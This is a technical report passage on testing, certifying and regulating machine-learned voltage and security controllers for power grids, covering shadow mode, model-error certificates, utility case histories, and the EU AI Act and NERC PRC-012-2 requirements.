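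When the attacker changed the settings of two inverters, the policies brought voltages back within limits. When the attacker lowered the settings of all three together, the policies kept the microgrids' voltages bounded, whereas without the policies the microgrids lost stability. This is good evidence that the policies do not depend on the simplifications of the training model. But the researchers matched the generator and inverter models on the two platforms, so this test would not have revealed an error common to both. They also ran 300 attacks on the simpler model and report a cluster of high rewards with a tail of lower ones, from which an operator cannot tell how many attacks broke the voltage limits.

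### Hardware in the loop

The 2023 study calls its transient simulation hardware-in-the-loop validation, but the network and inverters were simulated and the policies ran in Python on a computer. The term usually means that at least one real device exchanges signals with a simulated grid in real time. The device may be a controller or relay that handles only signals. In power-hardware-in-the-loop tests, an amplifier reproduces the simulated voltage so that a real inverter or battery can exchange power with the simulated network.

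The connection can distort the result because a delay between simulator and amplifier may cause oscillations that a real cable would not. *Hardware-Based Microgrid Coupled to Real-Time Simulated Power Grids* (2024) found that the delay in its setup depended only on the simulator's time step and had no significant effect on accuracy. Other laboratories need to measure the delay and its effect for their own equipment. *OptiQU* (2026), a project on voltage control, plans to check its laboratory against field conditions, then test every control method in the laboratory before using it on a real network.

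A neural network can take too long to compute to run on a real inverter, a problem that may not show up in simulation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Inverter Control* (2024) describes two uses of learning. The first method chose fixed settings for a conventional controller. These worked even better on real inverters than in simulation, with only a small spike when the second inverter connected. The second method used a neural network to adjust the settings continuously, but the researchers could not test it on the hardware because the network did not yet fit within the microcontroller's limits. The control loop runs 24,000 times a second, which leaves about 42 microseconds for each calculation.

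*Model-Free DRL Control for Power Inverters* (2026) addresses this by training a small network to imitate a larger one. In experiments on a physical inverter, the learned controller handled sudden load changes and wrong component values better than both a conventional controller and a predictive one. However, the policy ran in MATLAB on a host computer, so the experiment does not show that it would fit on a commercial inverter's processor.

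When a controller sends commands across a network, the communication equipment matters as much as the processor. *A Reinforcement Learning Engine with Reduced Action and State Space* (2024) used a testbed that connects a simulated grid to real protective devices through industrial control protocols. Such a test can reveal commands that arrive late or that a relay rejects.

Laboratory test platforms run at the speed of the real grid, so 30,000 week-long tests would take 575 years. Three successful tests cannot rule out a failure probability as high as 63 percent, even if the tests are independent. Laboratory tests are therefore best for finding errors in the simulator, which engineers can correct before running the large simulated samples again.

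### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the policy receives live measurements from the grid, and engineers record its actions without carrying them out. This tests the policy on real noise, missing data and unusual operating conditions, at no risk to customers. Cassiadoro and colleagues similarly propose running a learned contingency analysis tool in parallel with the existing one so that engineers can compare the results.

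But the loop is open, meaning that the existing controls determine what the policy receives as input next, so the policy's own mistakes cannot build up. After the outage that raised X to 0.25, with d = 0.06 and an existing controller with k = 2 controlling the inverter, the feeder's voltage deviation settles at 0.0467 pu. A policy with k = 5 in shadow mode receives this steady value and keeps recommending that the inverter absorb 0.133 pu of reactive power. The predicted deviation is 0.027 pu, which looks better than the existing controller's result. But if the policy controlled the inverter, the voltage would oscillate past the limit, as in the earlier calculation for this outage.

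An engineer can catch this by copying the recorded state into a simulator at regular intervals and letting the policy control the simulated grid from there. The result again depends on the simulator, but the starting states are real.

Evidence from shadow mode also accumulates slowly. If weeks were independent, 52 weekly runs without an unsafe recommendation would bound the failure rate at 5.6 percent a week. An ordinary year may also contain no severe disturbance.

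### Adding model error to a certificate

Test results on the simulator's accuracy can also strengthen a proof. If the real grid's next state always lies within ε of the model's prediction, then the real closed loop satisfies

x(t+1) = f_c(x(t), π(x(t)), w(t)) + δ(t), with |δ(t)| ≤ ε.

A verifier can treat δ as one more disturbance. A certificate that holds for every permitted δ then covers the real grid as well as the model, as long as the bound on δ is correct. Zhou and Zhang used the same idea for their learned microgrid model.

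On the original feeder, with X = 0.1 and k = 5, suppose the real voltage can differ from the model's by ε at each step. For d between 0.02 and 0.06, the earlier proof becomes

e(t) ≤ d + ε

e(t+1) ≥ 0.5d + 0.01 − 1.5ε

e(t+2) ≤ 0.75d + 0.005 + 1.75ε.

With ε = 0.002 and d = 0.06, the last bound is 0.0535 pu, so the certificate fails. An error of 0.002 pu grows to 0.0035 pu because the controller also reacts to earlier errors. If the engineer restricts d to 0.055 pu either side of zero, the bound falls to 0.04975 pu and the proof holds again, but for a smaller operating region. The deviation at the first step is then at most 0.0405 pu.

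Engineers can set ε by physical reasoning. In the restricted region the inverter never absorbs more than 0.185 pu, so a 10 percent error in X changes the voltage by at most 0.00185 pu, which the allowance covers. They can also set it from recordings, for example by taking the largest one-step prediction error in each of 99 past disturbances and using the 95th smallest of these as ε. The certificate would then cover the next disturbance with probability of at least 95 percent, if that disturbance is exchangeable with the recorded ones. Exchangeability is doubtful under a new policy, because its actions may push the inverter into a range where the model is less accurate. Engineers would need to measure the errors again with the new policy running, first on laboratory hardware.

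Such an allowance does not work for large changes. The outage that raises X to 0.25 would require an ε of about 0.028 pu, and the bound on the deviation would then be 0.095 pu, which is worse than with no inverter.

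## The operating record of machine-learned security assessment

Learned policies have hardly acted on real transmission grids, but since the late 1980s engineers have used machine learning to judge whether a grid is secure. Although a security classifier only gives advice, wrongly classifying a grid as secure can still lead to a blackout. Operators' use of these tools is therefore the closest guide to how they might treat a learned policy.

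### Security assessment by simulation

A control room without machine learning assesses dynamic security in a repeating cycle:

1. State estimation supplies the grid's current voltages and flows.
2. The software adds models of the generators, their controls and the loads.
3. It simulates each contingency on a list and checks that generators stay in synchronism and that voltage and frequency recover.
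4. It reports which contingencies the grid would not survive, and how much power each main corridor can carry safely.
5. It starts again with new measurements a few minutes later.

To find a corridor's limit, the software raises the power transfer until some contingency causes instability. If the grid survives every contingency at 2,100 MW but not at 2,200 MW, the limit is 2,100 MW minus a safety margin. If one simulation takes 10 seconds, simulating 1,000 contingencies takes almost three hours on one processor. Finishing within five minutes requires 34 processors for one transfer level, or 200 for six.

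Alstom Grid (2015), which supplied control-room software, explains that stability programs began as offline planning tools because they needed so much computing. They moved into control rooms as processors and software became faster. Operators can instead look up limits that engineers have calculated in advance. *Experiences and challenges in contingency analysis at Hydro-Quebec* (Huang, Loud and colleagues, 2012) reports that Hydro-Québec's control centre has had a tool for this since 1982. A review by CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, notes that some of the utility's limits were more than a year old and too conservative for the conditions in which operators applied them.

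### Where learning comes in

A learned model replaces some of these simulations. Engineers simulate thousands of operating conditions offline, label each result, and train the model to predict the label from quantities the control room measures.

Early work used decision trees, which ask a series of yes-or-no questions. Wehenkel (1998), in *Artificial Intelligence Methods for Voltage Stability Assessment*, gives a simple tree for one power plant, which counts as secure if it would stay in synchronism after a short circuit lasting 155 milliseconds. The tree classifies the plant as secure below 950 MW, and above 950 MW only if it also supplies reactive power. An engineer can check the second rule against physics. A generator that absorbs reactive power runs at a lower internal voltage, which leaves less electrical power to brake its rotor.

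Trees can also rank contingencies. Wehenkel trained them to estimate how much each outage reduces the load the grid can add before voltage collapses. For the loss of one line circuit, the average error was 22 MW. The training simulations were uncertain by about 40 MW, so a more accurate tree would have added little. The third use, setting transfer limits or operating rules, is the one that reached control rooms.

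The decision tree approach to transient stability assessment was about six years old when *Decision tree based transient stability method* tested it on the French grid in 1994. The study tested whether one tree could cover several contingencies and found "real promise" for utilities. In 1998, Wehenkel called the technology mature but added that it "needs motivations to be used".

### The arithmetic of rare events

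Most combinations of operating condition and contingency are secure, so a classifier's error rates are easy to misread. Suppose 1 percent of cases are insecure, and a classifier detects 99 percent of these (its recall) but raises a false alarm on 2 percent of the secure ones. The table shows the result for 100,000 cases.

| | Actually insecure | Actually secure |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled insecure | 990 | 1,980 |
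| Labelled secure | 10 | 97,020 |

The classifier raises two false alarms for every true one and still misses one in every hundred insecure cases. Its accuracy is 98 percent, but labelling every case secure would score 99 percent, so accuracy is as poor a guide here as it was for Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis's 14-bus classifier.

Operators can remove the false alarms by simulating every case labelled insecure. This takes 2,970 simulations instead of 100,000, but it does not catch the ten insecure cases labelled secure. *A Machine-learning based Probabilistic Perspective on Dynamic Security Assessment* (2019) similarly proposes using conventional assessment only for scenarios that the classifier rates as high-risk. In offline case studies, this cut the number of conventional assessments by up to 95 percent at the same risk tolerance. That figure is weak evidence about dynamic security, because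 the study left tests with dynamic metrics and multiple failures to future work.

The operator can trade one error for the other by changing the probability at which the classifier raises an alarm. If a false alarm costs F, a missed insecure case costs M, and the case is insecure with probability p, an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and no alarm has an expected cost of pM. Raising an alarm is cheaper when

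p > F/(F + M).

If a missed case is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the classifier should raise an alarm at any probability above 0.1 percent. This threshold works only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate near 0.1 percent, and checking that is hard because it takes thousands of cases with similar predictions.

A control room that assesses 1,000 contingencies every five minutes handles 288,000 cases a day. At the rates above, the classifier would miss about 29 of them. Some of these would probably be repeats, because the grid changes little in five minutes. A classifier that wrongly labels a contingency secure at noon will probably do so again at 12:05, and the grid could spend hours exposed to the same fault.

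Wehenkel describes a decision tree that predicts, 30 seconds after a generator trips in Brittany, whether the regional grid is heading for a voltage emergency. It was wrong on 8.5 percent of 1,156 test states, with 3.8 percent false alarms and 4.7 percent missed emergencies. These percentages are shares of all test states, so the last figure understates how often the tree missed an emergency when there was one. In the training data, 282 of 1,156 states were emergencies. If the test data had the same mix, the tree missed about 54 of 282 emergencies, or nearly one in five.

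Most of the missed states were less serious than this suggests. According to *Emergency state detection*, which describes the same tree, only 0.2 percent of the test states (about two) were missed and led directly to voltage collapse. In the other missed states, the grid survived with a smaller margin than the study required. An operator would need both the overall miss rate, which measures how well the tree does its stated job, and the rate of missed collapses, which measures how often its failure would black out customers.

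### What entered operation in France

In spring 1997, the French utility EDF, which then ran the country's transmission grid, used this approach to write operating guidelines for the south-east. Wehenkel reported in February 1998 that the guidelines were in use. Lebrevelc, Schlumberger and De Pasquale (1999), in *An application of a risk based methodology for defining security rules*, describe what are probably the same guidelines, for the French Riviera. They assessed many network situations, allowed for uncertainty in the models, and derived simple expressions for when a contingency would probably cause voltage collapse.

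EDF added the resulting criterion to its operating rules. Lebrevelc and colleagues report that EDF could then run the grid closer to its limits and save "a significant amount of money" on generation. This was an operating success, but it also left the grid with less spare margin to cover an error in the new rule.

RTE, which now runs that grid, is turning to real-time simulation to assess transient stability. *Lessons learnt on the EEAC method for fast contingency screening* (2026) explains that renewables and cross-border connections have made operating conditions so varied that simple guidelines prepared offline would have to be very conservative. To save computing, RTE has studied screening contingencies with the extended equal area criterion, a physical calculation rather than a learned one. It divides the generators into two groups and compares the energy that drives them apart with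 the energy available to pull them back together. RTE's choice does not show that EDF's older rules failed, because those rules concerned voltage collapse and this method concerns loss of synchronism.

### A learned tree and a handwritten rule in Québec

Hydro-Québec considered a learned rule for the special protection system at the Churchill Falls hydroelectric plant. After certain severe faults, the system automatically disconnects generating units to keep the rest of the grid in synchronism. It must disconnect enough units to keep the main grid stable, but disconnecting more than that wastes generation.

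Huang, Harrison and colleagues, in *Operation Rules Determined by Risk Analysis for Special Protection Systems at Hydro-Québec* (2004), studied a fault that removes two of the three parallel lines leaving the plant. They took 10,000 snapshots of the real grid from several years and kept about 4,600 in which all three lines were in service. They then ran about 13,000 stability simulations to find the smallest number of units that had to trip in each case. The existing rule was very cautious, calling for eight units to trip in 2,130 cases when only 205 of these needed all eight.

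They trained a regression tree, which predicts a number instead of a class, on 2,000 cases. It selected 8 of the 236 measurements as useful. Because such a tree predicts an average, its predictions are too low about as often as they are too high, so they added 0.45 to each prediction and rounded up. For example, a prediction of 2.7 units became four units, whereas rounding up alone would have given three.

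| Rule | Average number of units tripped unnecessarily |
|---|---|
| Existing rule, based on transfer margin | 2.70 |
| Regression tree with 0.45 added | 1.08 |
| New handwritten rule, based on transfer margin and spinning reserve | 1.62 |

The engineers responsible for the system rejected the tree because it still tripped too few units too often. They wrote a simpler rule using two of the measurements the tree had selected, the transfer margin and the spinning reserve (the spare capacity of units already running). A table for each measurement gives a number of units to trip, and the rule uses the smaller number. With 650 MW of reserve and a margin of 1,050 MW, the tables give six and four, so four units trip, compared with five under the old rule.

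The handwritten rule kept two-thirds of the tree's improvement and reduced the dangerous errors further. The engineers also expected it to work better with new equipment and during maintenance, because the transfer margin already reflects which lines are in service. Hydro-Québec's procedure was to test any such rule before installation by simulating it on a large, independent set of real snapshots and comparing it with the rule already in use.

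Even this rule would have limited authority, because the system is needed only after extreme events. Hydro-Québec requires the grid to survive normal contingencies without special protection. The 2004 account contains no operating results, because the new rules had not yet been implemented when it was written.

### Present use

The public accounts of US operators describe less ambitious uses. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists forecasts of battery charge and of large flexible loads, and a tool under development to find errors in market prices, but does not include security assessment among current uses. ERCOT considers machine learning a possible way to speed up security-constrained optimal power flow, because computing time limits how many studies it can run in real time. It attributes slow adoption partly to the difficulty of explaining a model's decisions,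 and also reports incomplete data and a shortage of staff trained in machine learning.

PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, has ended several AI projects. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) reports that one model forecast power exchanges with some neighbouring grids exceptionally well, but PJM dropped it because nobody had time to maintain it. Another project detected unusual loads as a storm crossed the region, but operators couldn't tell from the results what to do.

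PJM's most relevant project was on emergency load shedding. During a storm in 2022, operators faced 16 transmission outages, 10 contingencies and several overloaded parts of the grid at once, but their procedures were designed for one contingency and one constraint. Researchers developed a method that calculates how much load to shed and uses a clustering algorithm to suggest which distribution feeders to disconnect. The method passed its tests, but participants in an internal discussion concluded that an operator would still have to verify each plan before PJM sent it to a transmission owner.

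CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* draws on a survey of 109 participants in 26 countries, including 58 system operators, conducted in late 2022 and early 2023. The working group chose dynamic security assessment as one of five use cases, based on maturity and the industry's interest. The survey covered applications that organisations were only considering as well as those in use, so it does not measure how many were deployed.

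Cassiadoro and colleagues found in 2021 that most machine-learning methods proposed for power systems had never been used in practice. The reasons they list include a lack of testing on large grids and in adverse conditions, constant changes in topology, and a shortage of data from severe events. Similarly, *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023), from IEEE's protection committee PSRC, classes stability prediction as an emerging application and illustrates it on the 39-bus test system. In Ireland, where wind power often supplies much of the demand, the operator EirGrid assesses stability in real time, but its tool relies on simulation.

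| Case | Status | Role of the learned model | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDF, south-east France | In operation by 1998 | Source of operating rules | Lower generation costs |
| EDF, Brittany | Offline study | Predicts voltage emergencies | 8.5% of test states wrong |
| Hydro-Québec, Churchill Falls | Planned for use in 2004 | Guide to a handwritten rule | 40% fewer units tripped unnecessarily, in simulation |
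| ERCOT, battery and load forecasts | In operation | Forecasts for staff | Average errors of 6.2% and 6.6% in a typical week |
| PJM, power exchange forecast | Stopped before production | Forecast | Very accurate for some neighbouring grids |
| PJM, load shedding | Tested offline | Suggests feeders to disconnect | Successful tests |

This is a thin record for a technology more than 35 years old. The French accounts were written within about two years of the rules' introduction, and the Québec account before the new rule was in use, so they can't show how long the rules lasted, how often they were wrong in operation, or why anyone replaced them. A count of the insecure states a learned tool missed over several years in a control room would be far more useful than another test on simulated data.

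### Retraining after the grid changes

A new line or power station can suddenly make a classifier unreliable. Suppose a change in the grid raises the share of insecure cases from 1 to 5 percent and lowers the recall of a classifier trained before the change from 99 to 90 percent. Out of 100,000 cases, the classifier now misses 500 insecure ones instead of 10. Its overall accuracy falls only from 98.0 to 97.6 percent, so an engineer who monitors accuracy alone would hardly notice the problem.

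ERCOT retrains its forecasting models every day on the previous ten days of data. This works for a forecast because the actual load soon shows whether it was right. Measurements alone can't correct a security classifier, because most contingencies on the list do not occur. The engineer has to simulate them again on the new grid to obtain correct labels. Ten days of recent data would also contain few of the stressed conditions in which an error matters most.

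Some changes are gradual or come from outside the grid. Between March and May 2020, pandemic restrictions reduced PJM's weekday peak load by an average of 10.4 percent. Walter and colleagues say that it is hard to decide when a model's performance has fallen far enough to justify retraining it or returning to a backup system, and that alarms help only if staff are available to respond.

Engineers can prepare for a planned change by simulating the new layout and training a second model in advance. After an unexpected change, the control room has to go back to simulation or conservative limits until a new model has passed its tests. An operator therefore has to keep the conventional tools and staff who know how to use them.

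### Learned controllers with authority to act

A field trial of a learned controller is useful evidence if those who ran it report how long the controller ran, what it was allowed to change and what took over when it failed. None of the operators' accounts above describes a trial of a learned policy on a transmission grid in this detail. Diao, Shi and colleagues reported in 2020 that they had installed a prototype voltage policy in the control centre of Jiangsu province, China, where it exchanged data with the operator's energy management system every five minutes. Their evidence came from numerical studies on snapshots of the real grid, not from a long series of actions on the grid itself.

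Cassiadoro and colleagues list a Siemens software package that adjusts a grid automatically as generators and loads connect, but they give no site, duration or record of failures. PSRC describes a wide-area controller trained by reinforcement learning for a grid with a wind farm, and classes it as emerging.

PSRC does classify one neural network used in automatic switching as an existing application. After a fault on one phase of a line, breakers disconnect that phase, but the other two can keep a weak arc burning. Reconnecting the phase before the arc goes out brings the fault back. The neural network detects when the arc has gone out so that the line can reconnect successfully. Its task is narrow, and the result of each decision is clear within moments. A topology policy has a broader task, and a poor switching action may do no harm until another line trips hours later.

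Operators accept closed-loop automatic control when they can limit what it does. Parisot (2025), in *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)*, describes a controller that RTE uses to manage renewable generation on its 63 and 90 kV networks. Each controller covers about ten substations, uses model predictive control with an explicit grid model, and follows set-points from a higher level of control. Separate protection at the substations acts within milliseconds as a last resort. A learned policy could operate within the same limits, but NAZA's record is evidence only for limiting automatic control in this way, because its controllers are not learned.

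### From advice to action

Years of following a classifier's advice without a blackout are weak evidence that the advice was right. Suppose the classifier wrongly labels one contingency secure for ten hours a year, and that contingency occurs on average once every ten years. If the wrong label and the contingency are independent, they coincide about once every 8,760 years, so operators would learn almost nothing about this error from twenty years without a blackout. Regularly simulating a random sample of the cases labelled secure, as in Manoharan's audited screening, would be much more likely to find it.

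The operating record of an advisory tool also reflects the operators' judgement. If they reject three of every hundred switching actions it recommends, the grid's good record reflects the other 97, whereas an automatic policy would have carried out all hundred. The rejected actions are worth simulating to find out whether the operators prevented a problem or overruled a good decision.

Using a learned tool only to advise operators does provide good evidence about practical matters, such as how often measurements are missing, whether the software runs without interruption, and whether staff notice when a model needs retraining. PJM's abandoned forecast never controlled anything, but its use still showed that staff had failed to notice when the model needed retraining.

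Churchill Falls is a better precedent for automatic action than any advisory tool, because its engineers had to decide what they would allow to disconnect generators. They used the learned model to find out which measurements mattered, then chose a rule short enough to fit in a table. Developers of a learned voltage or load-shedding policy could do the same. The rule would lose some of the policy's performance, but operators could read all of it before it acted on the grid.

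## Evidence that operators and regulators could accept

The engineers at Churchill Falls could read their new control rule in two tables before approving it. Nobody can check a neural network with thousands of weights by reading it, so its owner has to offer other evidence, and current requirements specify only part of that evidence.

### What the rules ask today

In North American guidance, machine learning is mainly an aid to people. In November 2024, NERC published a white paper on machine learning in real-time operations, which, unlike a reliability standard, is not binding. ISON (2024), a network of system operators, describes research on AI as automated decision support, and ERCOT describes tools that give operators recommendations at critical moments. A person still makes the decision in these cases, so such guidance helps little with a control policy that acts by itself.

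The European Union's binding AI Act (European Union, 2024) lists AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity among the high-risk uses in Annex III. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), redefined "safety component" in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems that only optimise performance or automate a task have no safety function.

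These two tests can give different answers for the same policy. A provider could describe a voltage policy as a way to reduce losses, which is optimisation. The policy would still be a safety component if its failure could cause a dangerous blackout.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) define high-risk systems more narrowly. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the draft counts a system as high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity and its user is a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The table shows how the European Commission classifies some examples.

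| AI system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Detects anomalies that a grid operator then checks | No |
| Warns a control centre of a likely outage | No |
| Forecasts grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No |
| Monitors road traffic and adjusts traffic lights | Yes |

The first two are hard to tell apart. The Commission accepts that a malfunction in the imbalance forecast could affect grid stability, but the forecast is exempt because the Commission finds no direct link between it and the harm. None of the electricity examples is a controller. The closest comparison for a policy that sets voltages is probably the traffic-light system, which acts on the equipment itself.

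Having an operator approve each action does not guarantee an exemption. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, notes that under the draft guidelines a system can be high-risk even with a human involved, because classification depends on its intended purpose. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission drafted them before the new definition became law. It accepted comments until 23 July 2026.

The duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than first planned, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They include risk management, quality management, cybersecurity and monitoring after release. Only biometric systems in Annex III may need an outside assessment body, so the provider of a grid controller would assess its own product.

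Under the amendment, the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements, including quality management, record keeping and incident reporting, into the existing machinery safety law by August 2028. For aviation, the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules, without interfering with the existing certification system. Aviation authorities can therefore judge a learned component as part of the aircraft they already certify. The amendment makes no similar arrangement for electricity, where a learned controller's behaviour depends just as much on the system around it.

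### Remedial action schemes as a precedent

A remedial action scheme detects certain grid conditions and responds automatically, for example by disconnecting generators or customers. The Churchill Falls system is one such scheme. NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), standard PRC-012-2, exists because these schemes can themselves endanger the grid. FERC approved the standard in 2017.

Henneberg and Erwin, in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*, write that FERC called several earlier standards "fill in the blank" and objected that they gave responsibilities to the wrong bodies. A rule that merely required "adequate validation" of a learned policy would also be "fill in the blank", because it would not define what counts as adequate.

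Under the current standard, the owner must submit the scheme's design and supporting studies to the reliability coordinator, the body that oversees grid security across a wide area. The coordinator has four months to review them, and the owner can't put the scheme into service until it has resolved every reliability issue found. NERC chose the coordinator because it has the widest view of the grid and is less likely to have a business interest in the scheme. The table lists the main requirements and, in the last column, a proposal for how a regulator could adapt them.

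| PRC-012-2 requirement | Timing | Adaptation for a learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Review and approval | Before service | Also submit the weights, training conditions, operating region and known counterexamples |
| Evaluation on the current grid | Every five years | Repeat after any lasting change to the grid's layout |
| Analysis of each operation or failure to operate | Within 120 days | Analyse every limit violation and handover, and a random sample of other decisions |
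| Corrective action plan | Within six months of learning of a deficiency | Reduce the policy's authority until the correction works |
| Functional test | Every six years, or twelve for limited-impact schemes | Also replay old counterexamples |

The third row needs the most adaptation because a remedial action scheme acts rarely, while a policy that acts every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year. The standard also calls for checking whether the scheme "responded as designed". A learned policy has no written rule to compare its response with, so the owner must record the exact inputs and the version of the network, then replay the decision and check the result against the stated safety property.

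PRC-012-2 also requires the grid to remain stable and within its limits if any single component of the scheme malfunctions and triggers the scheme by mistake. The coordinator decides what counts as a component. If the coordinator counts the neural network as one, a malfunction could be any command the policy is allowed to issue, and the owner would have to show that the grid can tolerate every such command.

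A second test examines what happens if a component fails when the scheme is needed. Owners usually meet this kind of requirement by installing duplicate equipment, which protects against a broken processor. But two copies of the same neural network would give the same wrong answer, so the backup for a learned policy has to use different logic.

These two tests do not apply to schemes with "limited impact", which cannot cause cascading, instability or voltage collapse by acting wrongly or failing to act. One of NERC's examples is a scheme that sheds load to prevent voltage collapse in a contained area. NERC also accepts as a starting point an older category from the western grid, which covers schemes whose failure would cause the loss of less than 300 MW of load and less than 1,000 MW of generation.

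Such limits suit a learned policy, but an engineer must apply them to all copies of the policy together. Suppose 1,000 feeders use the same policy, each with one inverter that can absorb 0.2 Mvar. Losing one inverter would not matter to the transmission grid, but a faulty update that stopped all the inverters at once would remove 200 Mvar of absorption. PRC-012-2 concerns the bulk grid and would not normally cover a controller on one distribution feeder, so applying its method there would be voluntary.

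### An assurance case for the feeder

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a safety claim to its evidence and assumptions. The feeder controller with k = 5 can serve as an example in place of a trained voltage policy. Software limits the controller to 0.2 pu of reactive power in either direction. The claim is that when the feeder is in its usual layout and d is constant and within 0.055 pu of zero, the voltage deviation stays within 0.05 pu from the inverter's first action onwards.

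The shadow record in the table is invented. The other figures follow from the feeder's equations.

| Item | Evidence | Gap it closes | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and authority | Output limited to 0.2 pu | "Safe" now has a measurable meaning | A wrong command within the limit can cause a deviation of 0.075 pu |
| Operating region | \|d\| ≤ 0.055 pu, X = 0.1 | Users know when the claim applies | How often d leaves the region |
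| Model assumptions | Error of at most 0.002 pu per step | Small differences between model and feeder | Changes in d and errors in the meter |
| Certificate | Deviation of at most 0.04975 pu | Untested values of d, and all later steps | Software faults and other layouts |
| Contingency result | With X = 0.25, the deviation alternates between 0.011 and 0.055 pu | An unsafe layout is known in advance | The monitor must recognise it in time |
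| Adversarial search | Meter errors of 0.01 pu raise the deviation to 0.0525 pu | The effect of bad readings is known | The meter must be more accurate than this |
| Shadow record | 52 weeks without an unsafe recommendation | Missing data and software crashes | The policy's own actions had no effect on the grid |
| Fallback | A slower controller for X = 0.25 | The policy can stop safely after the outage | A sudden change in d during the handover |

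The items depend on one another. If the model can be wrong by ε at each step and the meter by μ, the earlier proof gives a deviation of at most

0.75d + 0.005 + 1.75ε + 0.75μ.

At d = 0.055, this stays within the limit only if

1.75ε + 0.75μ ≤ 0.00375.

The allowance of ε = 0.002 uses 0.0035 of this and leaves only 0.0003 pu for meter error. With a meter accurate to 0.002 pu, ε must be below 0.0013, so the engineer has to know X to within about 6.5 percent instead of 10. Any change in d between steps also has to fit within ε. A reviewer who checked the certificate, the meter's data sheet and the line data separately might accept all three, even though their combined errors are too large.

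The fallback needs a certificate of its own. Simply changing the gain to k = 2 after the outage that raises X to 0.25 causes one violation, because the inverter moves too far in one step. A slower version moves only halfway from the inverter's present setting to the one that the k = 2 rule gives. For positive d and deviations above 0.02 pu, this gives

e(t+1) = 0.5d + 0.25e(t) + 0.005.

If d = 0.055 and the feeder had settled before the outage, the deviation rises from 0.026 pu to 0.039, then 0.042, and settles at 0.043, staying within the limit throughout. In the model, if d stays constant, the deviation cannot exceed 0.0463 pu once the fallback is in control.

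The calculation also sets a deadline for the monitor. If the policy remains in control after the outage, its next three actions produce deviations of 0.048, 0.020 and 0.055 pu, so the fallback must take over before the third action. If the outage happens just after the inverter's first action, when the inverter is absorbing 0.175 pu, the policy's next action would return the deviation to 0.055 pu, so the fallback must take over at once. An engineer can test this requirement in the laboratory by delaying the breaker report.

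### Proof, parity or a protective layer

Engineers who demand proof can point to the OPF proxies, whose worst cases were far more severe than sampling had suggested. An average over tests is not enough if one bad action can black out a region. But requiring proof would rule out nearly all topology policies, while operators continue to rely on human judgement and handwritten rules that nobody has proved safe. A proof may also cover very little. In the feeder example, if ε rises to 0.004 pu, the certified range for d shrinks to 0.0507 pu even with a perfect meter, barely more than the 0.05 pu at which the feeder needs no controller.

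The alternative is to accept a policy that fails no more often than present practice. This is a fair standard, close to the one Hydro-Québec applies to its handwritten rules, but it is hard to verify when failures are rare. If the existing controls fail in one week out of 520, about once in ten years, an engineer needs 1,556 independent weeks without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that the policy is at least as good. That would take 30 years in shadow mode. A simulator can produce the weeks much faster, but the result depends on how accurately it represents the grid.

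Running both controllers on the same scenarios helps less than it may seem. Suppose that in 1,000 scenarios, only the policy fails in two and only the existing controls fail in five. If both were equally reliable, a split at least this favourable to the policy would still occur 23 percent of the time. Even when failure rates are equal, the consequences can differ, because a hundred copies of a policy can make the same mistake in the same minute, which a hundred operators rarely do.

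A third group would certify only a protective layer that checks the policy's commands. On the feeder, this layer first estimates d by subtracting the inverter's known effect from the measured deviation:

d̂ = e(t) − 0.1q(t).

It then permits only commands for which

|d̂ + 0.1q(t+1)| ≤ 0.037,

and replaces any other command with the nearest one that qualifies. The remaining 0.013 pu below the limit covers a model error of 0.002 in the estimate, another 0.002 in the prediction, and up to 0.009 for changes in d and meter errors. The inverter's authority is just sufficient. If the estimate is 0.057 pu, the largest possible in the region, absorbing 0.2 pu brings the predicted deviation down to 0.037.

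This proves that the voltage limit holds whatever the policy commands, even if the commands are random. It also tolerates much larger changes in d than the policy's own certificate does. However, the layer overrides the policy continuously once d settles above 0.0455 pu, so the learned part contributes almost nothing in the most stressed conditions.

The layer still depends on its model. Suppose d = 0.055 and the inverter is absorbing 0.18 pu when the outage raises X to 0.25. The layer, still using X = 0.1, would estimate d as 0.028 and permit the policy to inject 0.09 pu, which would raise the deviation to 0.0775. The layer therefore needs the same layout monitor as the policy.

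For a voltage policy with narrow authority, the protective layer is the best basis for approval, because a reviewer can understand it and its proof still holds after the policy is retrained. Statistical comparison can then show whether the policy is worth having. A topology policy is harder to approve this way because its protective layer would have to predict the flows after each switching action and every listed contingency, and an action that passes this check may still leave the grid in a poor position an hour later.

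### Evidence for each level of authority

A policy needs stronger evidence the more it can do without a person's approval. The table combines existing rules with proposals. The AI Act applies only to safety components within its scope, and PRC-012-2 applies only to remedial action schemes on the North American bulk grid.

| Authority | Example | Evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline study | Selects outages for planners to simulate | Results on unseen cases; full simulation of a random sample of the outages it discards | Planning standard TPL-001-5.1 requires reasons for the selection; the sampling is a proposal |
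| Advice to an operator | Recommends a switching action | Simulation of each action before use; a shadow record; a record of rejected advice | Proposal, plus AI Act duties from December 2027 |
| Automatic action within narrow bounds | Feeder inverter limited to 0.2 pu | Certificate for the policy or its protective layer; contingency tests; failure search; tested fallback | PRC-012-2 rules for limited impact and AI Act duties; the certificate and failure search are proposals |
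| Wide automatic action | Switches lines across a transmission grid | All of the above for every permitted layout and every change between layouts; independent review; gradual increases in authority | Full PRC-012-2 review and AI Act duties; the rest is a proposal |

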